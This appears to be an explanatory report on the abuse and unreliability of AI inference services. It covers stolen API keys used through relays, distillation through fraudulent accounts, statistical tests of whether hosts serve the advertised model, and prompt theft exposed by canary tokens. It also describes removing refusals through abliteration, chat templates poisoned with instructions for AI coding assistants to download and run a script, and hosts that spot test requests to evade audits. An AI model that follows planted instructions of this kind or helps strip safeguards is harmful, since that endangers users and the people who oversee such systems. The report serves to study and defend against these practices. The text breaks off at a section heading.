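In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make images that its rules prohibit, and it found that the keys had been stolen. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group it calls Storm-2139 took keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. The group then allegedly used the image generator DALL-E to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

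Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the group collected login details that customers had exposed in public sources. Programmers sometimes leave a key in code they publish, for example, and thieves run programs that search for published keys. Microsoft did not know exactly how the group got all of the keys.

The complaint describes the discovery only briefly, but it does explain how Microsoft responds to abuse. When its monitoring software flags a customer and its reviewers confirm a pattern of abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

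This procedure can work well for a stolen key, because the email goes to the customer, who can tell Microsoft that someone else made the requests and replace the key. If the customer doesn't read the email, Microsoft may suspend the victim of the theft. The monitoring could also miss some thieves. Three of the alleged users got into Microsoft's systems but did not appear to make anything that broke its content rules, so a classifier for prohibited images would have had nothing to flag. The key's owner might still have noticed an unexpectedly large bill.

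Microsoft could not easily tell from its logs who was behind each request either. The group's users sent requests to a relay server, which forwarded them to Azure with a stolen key. Microsoft therefore saw the victim's account and a request from the relay. The relay kept its own log of prompts and saved the images to a computer at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) address in Virginia, so some of the most useful evidence was on a competitor's machine.

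The group's activity extended beyond Microsoft. According to the complaint, one defendant had a version of the relay for Google's cloud, along with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Two others had versions that worked with Azure and several other companies' AI services. If Google had looked only at its own logs, it might have seen a few customers behaving oddly, with no sign that the same people were using Azure.

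### What the court orders allowed

Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the lawsuit to 19 December 2024, almost five months after the discovery. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia under computer misuse, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws. The group had used one .org and one .net web address, and Microsoft argued that the court had jurisdiction partly because the companies that manage all such addresses are based in Virginia, and partly because of the AWS computer.

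The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. The filings became public on 10 January 2025. According to Microsoft, the seizure disrupted the group's service and set its members against one another. They speculated about the defendants' identities in channels Microsoft was watching, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One sender claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft did not confirm the number. Some members published the lawyers' personal details.

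By 27 February, Microsoft was ready to name four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had traced others to Austria, Illinois and Florida, and three of the alleged users to Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. It was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

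Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations up to June 2026, credits the court order with cutting off the group's income. It mentions no arrests or judgment in this case, though it reports arrests in Nigeria in one other case and prison sentences in Egypt in another. A Virginia court can transfer control of a web address within weeks but has little power over someone in Iran.

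Most operators also lack the resources for a lawsuit like this. Microsoft's staff and outside lawyers spent months on the case. A hosting firm with a dozen employees can cancel a stolen key as quickly as Microsoft can, but it probably can't afford to find out who used it.

Operators can make stolen credentials less useful. Microsoft advises customers to switch their live services from API keys to its Entra login system, which issues tokens. Customers who keep using keys should replace them regularly. The research grids are making a similar change.

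### Token thefts and resellers in autumn 2026

Thieves were still targeting AI credentials two years after Microsoft's discovery. On 4 November 2026, Arghire reported in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that three companies serving software developers had disclosed break-ins. Arghire linked the disclosures to a wider pattern of hackers stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or running language models on somebody else's account.

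Companies like these can be attractive targets because they may store the credentials of the businesses whose software they run or connect. One break-in could expose keys for several AI operators. Each operator would see a few of its customers behaving strangely, but only the hacked company could list all the keys at risk. The operators therefore depend on that company to detect the theft and warn its customers quickly.

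Stolen access can also end up with people who want to attack other computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its explanation that attackers were combining widely available hacking programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC did not say how many attacks relied on resellers. If operators shut down every reseller, some attackers would presumably switch to open models, which they can run on their own machines.

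The NCSC also warned that attackers using AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A company that checks for exposed keys once a month could therefore find one far too late. But the agency thought the weaknesses themselves were not new, and that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

### Thousands of accounts working together

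A reseller can open accounts under false pretences instead of stealing keys. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

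Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

Individual requests could look just as ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. A reviewer who saw this prompt once would have no reason to object. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

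To connect the accounts, Anthropic had to look at more than the text. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic traced some of them to particular researchers through metadata, the technical details sent with each request. Metadata from other accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the third campaign matched MiniMax's published product plans. In some cases, other companies told Anthropic that they had seen the same people behaving the same way on their platforms.

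These are Anthropic's own findings about competitors, and Anthropic used the same post to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three developers had publicly responded. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. OpenAI's statement makes the general accusation against DeepSeek more credible but does not confirm Anthropic's numbers or its claims about the other two companies.

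The developers bought their access from commercial resellers, whose accounts were spread across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and also served unrelated customers. Individual bans achieved little because the reseller replaced the accounts, and a ban on all of them would also cut off the unrelated customers, some of whom may not have known that their supplier was breaking the rules.

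The clouds make such a network harder to investigate, because each seller has payment details only for its own customers. Anthropic did not say which clouds the resellers used. If some of the accounts were on Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS could have compared their billing records. But Bedrock generally stored no prompts in February 2026, so AWS would have had no old prompts to compare with those Anthropic found on its own service.

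Anthropic has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts and prompts typical of distillation. It has also tightened identity checks for education, security research and start-up accounts, which abusers exploited most often. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Other operators would need warnings within a day to respond while a campaign is still running.

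### How companies warn one another

Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and "relevant authorities", but does not name the recipients. An indicator is a clue that another company can search for in its own records, such as the network address of a reseller's server.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and model abilities that could cause serious harm. Its members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This group includes the main developers and cloud providers involved in selling Claude and GPT models, so it could in principle connect the different parts of a campaign like the one Anthropic described.

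The members did not include the small hosts that serve open models or any Chinese developers or hosts. Someone banned from Claude could therefore move to an open model at a host that had received no warning. A router such as OpenRouter could pass warnings on to the more than 80 operators it works with, but each new recipient makes a leak more likely. A dishonest host might be reselling stolen access itself. Labels like those in the grids' Traffic Light Protocol would help only if recipients could be trusted to obey them.

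### Sharing accounts or sharing clues

Operators could exchange a list of abusive accounts, like the grids' emergency suspension list. An operator that received a name could block it immediately, without repeating the investigation. But AI companies have no equivalent of the certified names on the grid list. They would have to exchange email addresses, payment details or company names, which a reseller with 20,000 accounts can supply in large numbers.

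A list of accounts could also punish the wrong people. If Microsoft had shared the names on the accounts that Storm-2139 used, the list would have included the companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Other operators might then have cut off businesses that had lost a key but done nothing else wrong. The grids also suspended the owners of stolen credentials, but they could confirm a physicist's identity and then restore access. A company on an AI blacklist might not know that the list existed or whom to ask for a correction.

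Technical indicators fit stolen access better because they describe what the thief is doing. Microsoft could have given Google the address of Storm-2139's relay. Google could then have searched its logs for requests from that address, contacted the customers whose keys were used, and replaced the keys. The same address would work for any number of stolen keys, as long as the thieves kept using that relay.

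The recipient still has to investigate, because an indicator can match innocent customers. If Google finds the address in the records of six accounts, five may belong to thieves and the sixth to a company that rented the same cloud server a month later. Patterns in the text of requests are less likely to go out of date than network addresses, but an operator with zero data retention could look for them only in new requests.

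Privacy law also makes indicators easier to share than prompts, though some are still restricted. Names, email addresses and often network addresses count as personal data under the EU's GDPR, so a company needs a lawful reason to pass them on. It has a stronger case for sending one address linked to a particular attack than for giving its competitors a permanent list of people it suspects. Prompts are riskier because they may contain information about people uninvolved in the misuse. Operators can avoid some of this risk by describing a pattern in general terms instead of sending examples.

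Competition law is a greater obstacle to a list of accounts. If rival companies agree not to serve somebody, they may be accused of an illegal boycott. The list would also show them their competitors' customers. Technical warnings carry less risk. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats, such as malicious software and network addresses, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Warnings about distillation are harder to classify, because the suspected abuser may itself be a competitor. Companies would face less legal risk if each received the evidence and decided independently whether to ban the customer.

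A stolen key is the easiest thing to warn another operator about. If Microsoft finds a Google key on a thief's server, it can send the key to Google, which can look up the owner and cancel it. Microsoft doesn't need to know who the owner is, and no third company has to be told.

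## One open model, many hosts: differing versions and fixes that do not spread

A host that downloads an open model gets the weights and a few small text files. It supplies its own machines, serving software and settings, so customers of two hosts can see different behaviour from the same download. The developer may learn of this only from complaints. It can correct its own files, but it can't install the correction at a company it has no contract with.

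### How the same weights give different answers

Many hosts store the weights at lower precision, which slightly changes the probability the model gives to each possible next token. A few different tokens early in a long answer can change the rest of it. Answers also depend on the host's settings, such as "temperature", which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, traces a significant portion of the odd test scores that users reported for Kimi K2 Thinking to wrong settings of this kind in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Moonshot now enforces the right settings on its own service, but other hosts choose their own.

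A host also needs the model's chat template, a small script that arranges a conversation in the format the model learned in training. If the model can use tools, such as a web search, the serving software has to recognise tool requests in the model's output. A mistake in either can make a good model give poor results.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an extreme case. vLLM is a popular open-source program for serving models. One of its contributors ran Kimi K2 on it and sent 4,000 test requests, which produced 218 valid tool calls. The same requests had produced 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

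The biggest problem was that prompts lacked the marker for the start of the model's reply. The template adds this marker only if the serving software passes it a certain option. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only options that the template's code declared by name, and the code did not declare this one. Without the marker, the model continued the user's text instead of answering it. In some other conversations, vLLM converted an empty message into a snippet of code, which the template then inserted into the prompt. vLLM also discarded usable tool calls when the model labelled them in an unexpected format.

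After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Another 318 were still invalid, some because the model called tools that were not in the request. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that prevents this, and vLLM had no equivalent.

Hosts also differ in less visible ways. Li and colleagues found that some hosts report a failed request as a success and return an empty answer, which a deployer's software could then treat as the model's reply.

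### Moonshot's checks on other hosts

Moonshot created a public test, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, to find hosts with problems like these. It sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service.

Part of the test measures whether the host's model calls a tool in the same situations as Moonshot's. The score, called F1, combines the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. After the repairs, vLLM had 82% on the first and 85% on the second, for an F1 of almost 84%. A perfect score is unrealistic because the model's choices are partly random. When Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly, K2 0905 averaged 84% and K2 Thinking 76%, so Moonshot set the pass marks slightly lower, at 80% and 73%.

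On 15 November 2025, two of the 12 outside hosts that Moonshot tested with K2 0905 missed the threshold, Groq with 70% and Nebius with 51%. Two of the 11 hosts of K2 Thinking also missed it, NovitaAI narrowly and Chutes with 68%.

The other part of the test measures how many tool calls have a valid format. The table shows the results for hosts that Moonshot tested with both models and for two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang.

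| Host or program | Valid tool calls, K2 0905 | Valid tool calls, K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| Infinigence | 100% | 99.9% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |

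A host's results with one model are a poor guide to its results with another. DeepInfra made no format errors with K2 0905 but got about one call in eight wrong with K2 Thinking. AtlasCloud's results were close to SGLang's for both models, and Together's were fairly close to vLLM's. AtlasCloud and Together may have been running these standard programs without anything like the Enforcer. If so, an improvement to one program could help several hosts.

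Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so it benefits if they do badly. But it published the test program and half of the test requests, which lets hosts check their own results.

Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its K2.6 model. It first checks whether the host enforces the right settings, then tests image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot promised a public ranking and gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems before launch. A host may lose some customers because of a poor ranking, but Moonshot cannot suspend the host. None of the checks covers safety, so a host that does not screen for misuse could still get a perfect score.

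### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

A customer who doubts that a host is running the advertised model can compare the host's answers with those from a trusted endpoint. Models answer partly at random, so one different answer does not prove that the models differ. The customer needs to know whether the answers differ more than chance would explain.

Suppose a router asks a model to name a colour in one word. On the developer's own service, the model answers "blue" 60% of the time, "red" 30% and "green" 10%. The router sends the same request to a host 50 times. If the host's answers followed the same distribution, there would be about 30 blues, 15 reds and 5 greens, but the host returns 20 blues, 18 reds and 12 greens.

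For each colour, the router squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divides by the expected number:

- blue: (20 − 30)² / 30 = 3.3
- red: (18 − 15)² / 15 = 0.6
- green: (12 − 5)² / 5 = 9.8

The total is 13.7. If the host were running the same model with the same settings, a total this high would occur only about once in 1,000 tests, so this is good evidence that its model or settings differ. A second host returns 27 blues, 16 reds and 7 greens, which gives a total of 1.2. A host with the same model and settings would score at least 1.2 in more than half of tests. The second host therefore passes, although its model could still behave differently on other questions.

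The test doesn't identify what caused the difference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a changed system prompt or setting can shift the answers even when the model is the same. A host that added its own safety instructions could therefore fail the test. A router that tests 80 honest hosts and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time will also wrongly flag about four of them, unless it corrects for the number of tests.

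Counting identical answers doesn't work for long texts, which rarely repeat. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares pairs of answers and counts the positions where both have the same character. Suppose two answers from the trusted endpoint match at 120 positions on average, two from the host match at 130, and one from each match at 100. The test adds the first two numbers and subtracts twice the third, which gives 50. If both endpoints served the same model, the result would be close to zero. To check whether 50 is unusually high, the tester can mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and see how often a random split gives 50 or more.

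In simulations with about 250 answers, the method typically detected a modified model 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of the small Llama 3 model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team said it had not shared the work with any of the companies before publication.

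### Newer audits

Two years later, differences between hosts were still easy to find. *Ventor-QTest*, by Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent (2026), compared six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own service by sending 12 short prompts 50 times each, much as in the colour example. All six hosts gave a significantly different mix of answers, even after correction for multiple tests. A second check of DeepSeek's own service found no difference.

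To measure the size of the difference, Wu and colleagues used a quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible answer, the calculation multiplies the host's share by the natural logarithm of the host's share divided by the trusted share, and then adds the results. For the first host in the colour example, this is

0.40 × ln(0.40/0.60) + 0.36 × ln(0.36/0.30) + 0.24 × ln(0.24/0.10) ≈ 0.11.

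The researchers also subtracted the amount expected by chance. The outside hosts' averages ranged from 0.12 at DeepInfra to 0.57 at Alibaba's cloud. DeepInfra's endpoint was labeled FP8, a lower-precision format, which might explain some of its difference. The scores don't measure the hosts' quality, and they had little connection with the hosts' accuracy on a set of hard science questions.

Averages can also hide occasional large errors. If a host runs a model on 20 machines and misconfigures one, most customers may notice nothing. Wu and colleagues looked for such errors by having each host generate 20 long passages. DigitalOcean's passages varied most in how far they departed from what DeepSeek's own service would have written. On a test of computer tasks, DigitalOcean's success rate fell from 83% on the quarter of tasks requiring the least output to 14% on the quarter requiring the most.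 A faulty machine has more chances to spoil a long task, but long tasks are also harder, and the researchers ran the two tests at different times. They treated a connection between the two results as a possibility to investigate.

Lower precision is harder to detect in small models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a simple text classifier to answers that Gao and colleagues published. The classifier almost always recognised reduced precision in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, but did no better than guessing on the 8-billion-weight version.

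A dishonest host can also try to recognise test requests and answer them with the right model, while sending everyone else's to a cheaper one. Testers can make this harder by using new, ordinary-looking questions each time, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes. Even so, a passed test covers only the answers the tester collected. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes this limit of its own tests of unofficial resellers, one of which sold versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini whose answers differed from the official ones.

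Hosts rarely announce what they have changed, so customers have to rely mostly on such tests. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect answers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) reviewed the public documents of ten commercial gateways and found no clear disclosure of the practices it investigated.

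### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

A closed model can also behave differently on different clouds. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had prepared for much longer prompts. On Anthropic's own service, it initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

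The other two faults began on 25 August and did not affect the partner clouds. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a hidden error in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips and sometimes removed the most likely next token from Claude's options. Anthropic gave percentages only for the first fault.

Anthropic took about a month to find and correct the first fault. Its regular tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users' complaints seemed to contradict one another, since each fault had different symptoms on different machines. Anthropic's privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the faulty conversations unless users had reported them. The company has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

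Anthropic corrected the first fault on its own service on 4 September. According to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*, the rollout finished on 16 September on Vertex AI and 18 September on Bedrock. Even with only two partners, the correction took two more weeks to reach everyone. But the separate clouds also protected most of their customers from the faults. When several companies run a model, one company's mistake is less likely to affect all of the model's users.

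### How a fix reaches independent hosts

Nobody could complete a similar rollout for Kimi. Moonshot corrected the chat template and put the new version in Hugging Face's public library. Each host that kept its own copy then had to notice the change, download the template and restart the model. A related correction to vLLM required a separate software update. vLLM's blog post specified which version of the template to use, but the model's name had not changed, so customers could not see whether their host had updated. Moonshot lists incorrect software versions as one reason some hosts may fail its tests.

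Security fixes for serving software have to reach hosts the same way. The developers of vLLM or SGLang can publish a patch and a warning, but they can't install the patch for hosts or make anyone read the warning. Hosts also have a reason to wait, because an update can break a working service. For example, vLLM's rule about undeclared options was a security measure, and it helped to disable Kimi's tool calls. Careful hosts will test an update first, which gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

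A research grid could give its sites seven days to fix a critical flaw, inspect some of their machines and suspend sites that did nothing. No organisation does this for AI hosts. A router could require its hosts to report which version of the serving software they run and stop sending customers to those that missed a deadline, but it would have to rely largely on the hosts' own reports.

Moonshot tries to make updates easier by working with the developers of vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers. If they fix a problem in one of these programs, hosts get the fix with their next update instead of each having to find it. Early access to new models has a similar purpose to the grids' staged rollout.

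A safety fix in the weights is harder to spread because each host has to download and test a very large file, and its customers may ask to keep the old version.

Some hosts don't want safety fixes. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that by the end of the month, a Palo Alto company called Abliteration was offering a version without many of the safeguards. The company advertises AI that "doesn't say no". If Z.ai strengthened GLM-5.3's refusals, Abliteration would have no reason to adopt the new version unless it could remove them again.

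No one appears to have published a measure of how quickly hosts install new weights, templates or serving software. Li and colleagues come closest. They saw old versions still in use, but they note that measuring how fast one version replaces another would require usage data matched to release dates, which they did not have.

A router could collect some of this information. After a developer corrects a template, the router could send a few test prompts to every host each day and record when the answers begin to match those of the corrected version. For a safety fix, the prompts would include requests that the corrected model should refuse. After a month, the router's operator could see how many hosts had updated and how long they had taken.

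### Withdrawing a model

When Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock's customers lost access to it. A developer that regrets releasing open weights can delete its own download page, but people who already have the file can still run and share it. Hugging Face can remove copies that others uploaded to its library, but not copies elsewhere.

In November 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) examined how the company was using this power. In July, its library held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that somebody had removed their safeguards. Abliteration relies on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part makes the model much less likely to refuse. Free tools such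 as Heretic let people remove a model's safeguards themselves.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, break into them or write malicious code. In early October, it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader, Audnai, still offered another GLM-5.3 model with nearly the same name, minus "for offensive cyber", and claimed that this model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader's version also remained online, although the uploader described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

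These models could help attackers. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone.

Hugging Face has a difficult decision about which models to remove. Models without safeguards aren't necessarily designed for crime, and security researchers use them to investigate weaknesses. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. If Hugging Face judges models mainly by their names, uploaders can choose less revealing ones. Removing a model will not stop a determined criminal, but it makes the model harder to find for people who lack the skill to strip the safeguards themselves.

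Another case that month involved models that endangered the people who downloaded them. The security company malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model collections on Hugging Face and found five harmful ones with 2,428 downloads between them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that two contained a hidden Windows program that lets an attacker control the computer. The other three had altered chat templates with instructions for AI programming assistants to download and run a script.

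All five models were still online on 27 November. Two days later, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled them, but that Ollama, which has its own model library, was still offering a file identical to one of the five. The file's page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick also noted that people who had already downloaded the models still had the harmful files on their computers.

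The two models with the hidden Windows program also show why hosts may be wary of automatic updates. People who downloaded them before 26 November got the program but nothing that would start it. That day, the uploader changed the chat template so that the models' replies began with a command to run the program. Installing the update was therefore more dangerous than keeping the old version. Moonshot had used the same kind of update to repair Kimi, so a host needs to know who published a new template and what changed in it before installing it.

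Hugging Face and Ollama could catch exact copies of files they have removed by exchanging the files' digital fingerprints. KIberblick used such a fingerprint to confirm that the two files were the same, without downloading the model. But even a tiny change to a file gives it a new fingerprint, so an uploader could get past the check by saving the weights at a different precision and uploading the model again.

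## OpenRouter, November 2026: prompt theft at the operators behind a router

A customer can test from outside whether a host is running the right model, but it is harder to find out what the host does with the prompts it receives. From July to November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos tried to find out by sending nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services, then waiting for somebody to use the secrets. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, led the work. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reports that Dragos found three break-ins, other theft of prompts, and services that ignored zero data retention settings.

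OpenRouter sent its customers' requests to some of the operators involved. It removed three operators from its service within three days. Most of the Dragos dates in the timeline below come from *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June to 14 July | Customers send the operator Together most of the prompts that an intruder later downloads |
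| July | Dragos begins sending prompts with fake secrets |
| Mid-July | The earliest of the three break-ins begins |
| 22 October | An automated program stops opening the links in prompts sent to MiniMax's models |
| Late October | A thief copies everything Dragos sends to one operator during a few short periods |
| 1 November | An attacker starts using an AI hacking program to check stolen keys |
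| 11 November | eSecurity Planet reports a break-in at Fireworks that exposed Notion users' chats |
| 19 November | Dragos publishes its findings |
| 21 November | OpenRouter starts emailing customers; Together and Novita publish notices |
| 22 November | OpenRouter announces that it has removed three operators |
| 24 November | MiniMax publishes its explanation |
| 1 December | OpenRouter has still not named the three operators |

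### How a used token reveals a leak

Dragos's fake secrets were canary tokens, which alert their owner when anyone uses them. They included private web links and working keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, where Dragos logged every action. iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026) adds that some prompts contained passwords for remote logins or links to private code repositories.

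Dragos put each secret in only one request. Suppose that on 3 August it sends one AWS key to operator A and a different key to operator B. If somebody tries A's key on 5 August, they must have got it from A or another company that handled that request. Dragos can then look up the prompt, model, router and privacy setting involved, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026).

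When a key is used, it shows which route the prompt took, but several companies may have handled the prompt along it. Encryption protects a prompt while it travels between companies, but iMagazine notes that each company has to decrypt it to see where to send it next. Dragos therefore looked for ways to reveal which companies are on a route.

In one method, Dragos included the address of an image on its own server in each request. Any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the error message from the next company in one of its own, so the final message exposed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes in these ways, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Customers usually pay by the token, and hidden text can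 also change the model's answers.

Comparing routes can narrow the search further. If the secrets in A's requests leak only when A serves one particular model, the most likely source is whoever runs that model for A. A similar comparison later pointed to MiniMax.

An unused token doesn't prove that the operator is safe. Suppose a thief copies 1% of an operator's requests at random and tries every key in them. If Dragos sends that operator 200 keys, the chance that the thief tries at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the thief tries only one in ten of the copied keys, the chance falls to about 18%. A thief who wants business plans and ignores passwords may never set off an alarm. Dragos therefore found at least three break-ins and may have missed others.

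### Three break-ins that the operators had missed

None of the three operators knew about the break-ins until Dragos told them. The thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the operators had handled them alongside the fake secrets, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Dragos could not count the real customers affected because it received alerts only about its own tokens.

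The largest break-in involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent them to one operator during a few short periods in late October, and the thief got every request from those periods, including some that the operator had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the thief was copying requests as they arrived at the operator, before they reached the machines that run the models. KBY Technologies stresses that this is Dragos's interpretation and that nobody has confirmed the cause.

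If Dragos is right, the thief copied these requests before the operator could delete them, so zero data retention could not have protected them. In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention setting. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

The thieves tested some keys within hours. They searched the AWS accounts for files and more passwords, and tried to add users so they could get back in later. They also tried to create keys for Amazon's Bedrock service, which would have let them run AI models at the account owner's expense. A key in a prompt sent to a different company could therefore expose the account owner to the kind of theft Storm-2139 committed.

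One attacker appears to have broken into two of the operators at the same time, since somebody used secrets from both on a single rented server. Neither operator could have discovered this from its own records, but Dragos could because it had sent secrets to both.

On 1 November, the attacker began using ARTEX, an AI program that looks for ways into computer systems, to confirm that the stolen keys still worked. ARTEX sometimes identified itself to AWS as "artex-agent" or "artex-judge-r121". Dragos found neither name on any public list of warning signs, so it recommended that other companies add both to their detection systems. But the names appeared in only a small fraction of the traffic and don't identify a particular attacker. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that about 1,400 copies of ARTEX were reachable on the internet in early November.

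EGI had tested its sites with attacks it staged itself, so it knew in advance what the sites should find. Dragos only supplied the bait, which makes its results more informative about actual theft, but they don't show how well the operators would have handled a break-in they had noticed.

### Sellers who read their customers' prompts

Dragos also found sellers who could read prompts without breaking into anything. An AI marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, and some sellers turned on logging and collected whatever customers sent them.

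The sellers that Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. Attempts to use several of the AWS keys came from the same computer. A seller who makes money from stolen passwords can afford to charge less than an honest one, so a customer or router that always chooses the lowest price may send more requests to thieves.

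One of the AWS keys had reached the seller in France through a router that passed some of its traffic to the marketplace without giving customers any way to know. The people running the router later told Dragos that they had stopped. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that Dragos didn't name the marketplace or say that it belonged to OpenRouter.

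This shows that zero data retention has a limit even without a break-in. McDaniel points out that a customer's privacy setting binds only the first company to receive the request. If that company passes the prompt to others, the customer relies on it to pass on the setting and on the others to obey it. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools to keep secrets out of prompts, so his employer benefits if customers stop relying on operators' promises.

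### The links sent to MiniMax

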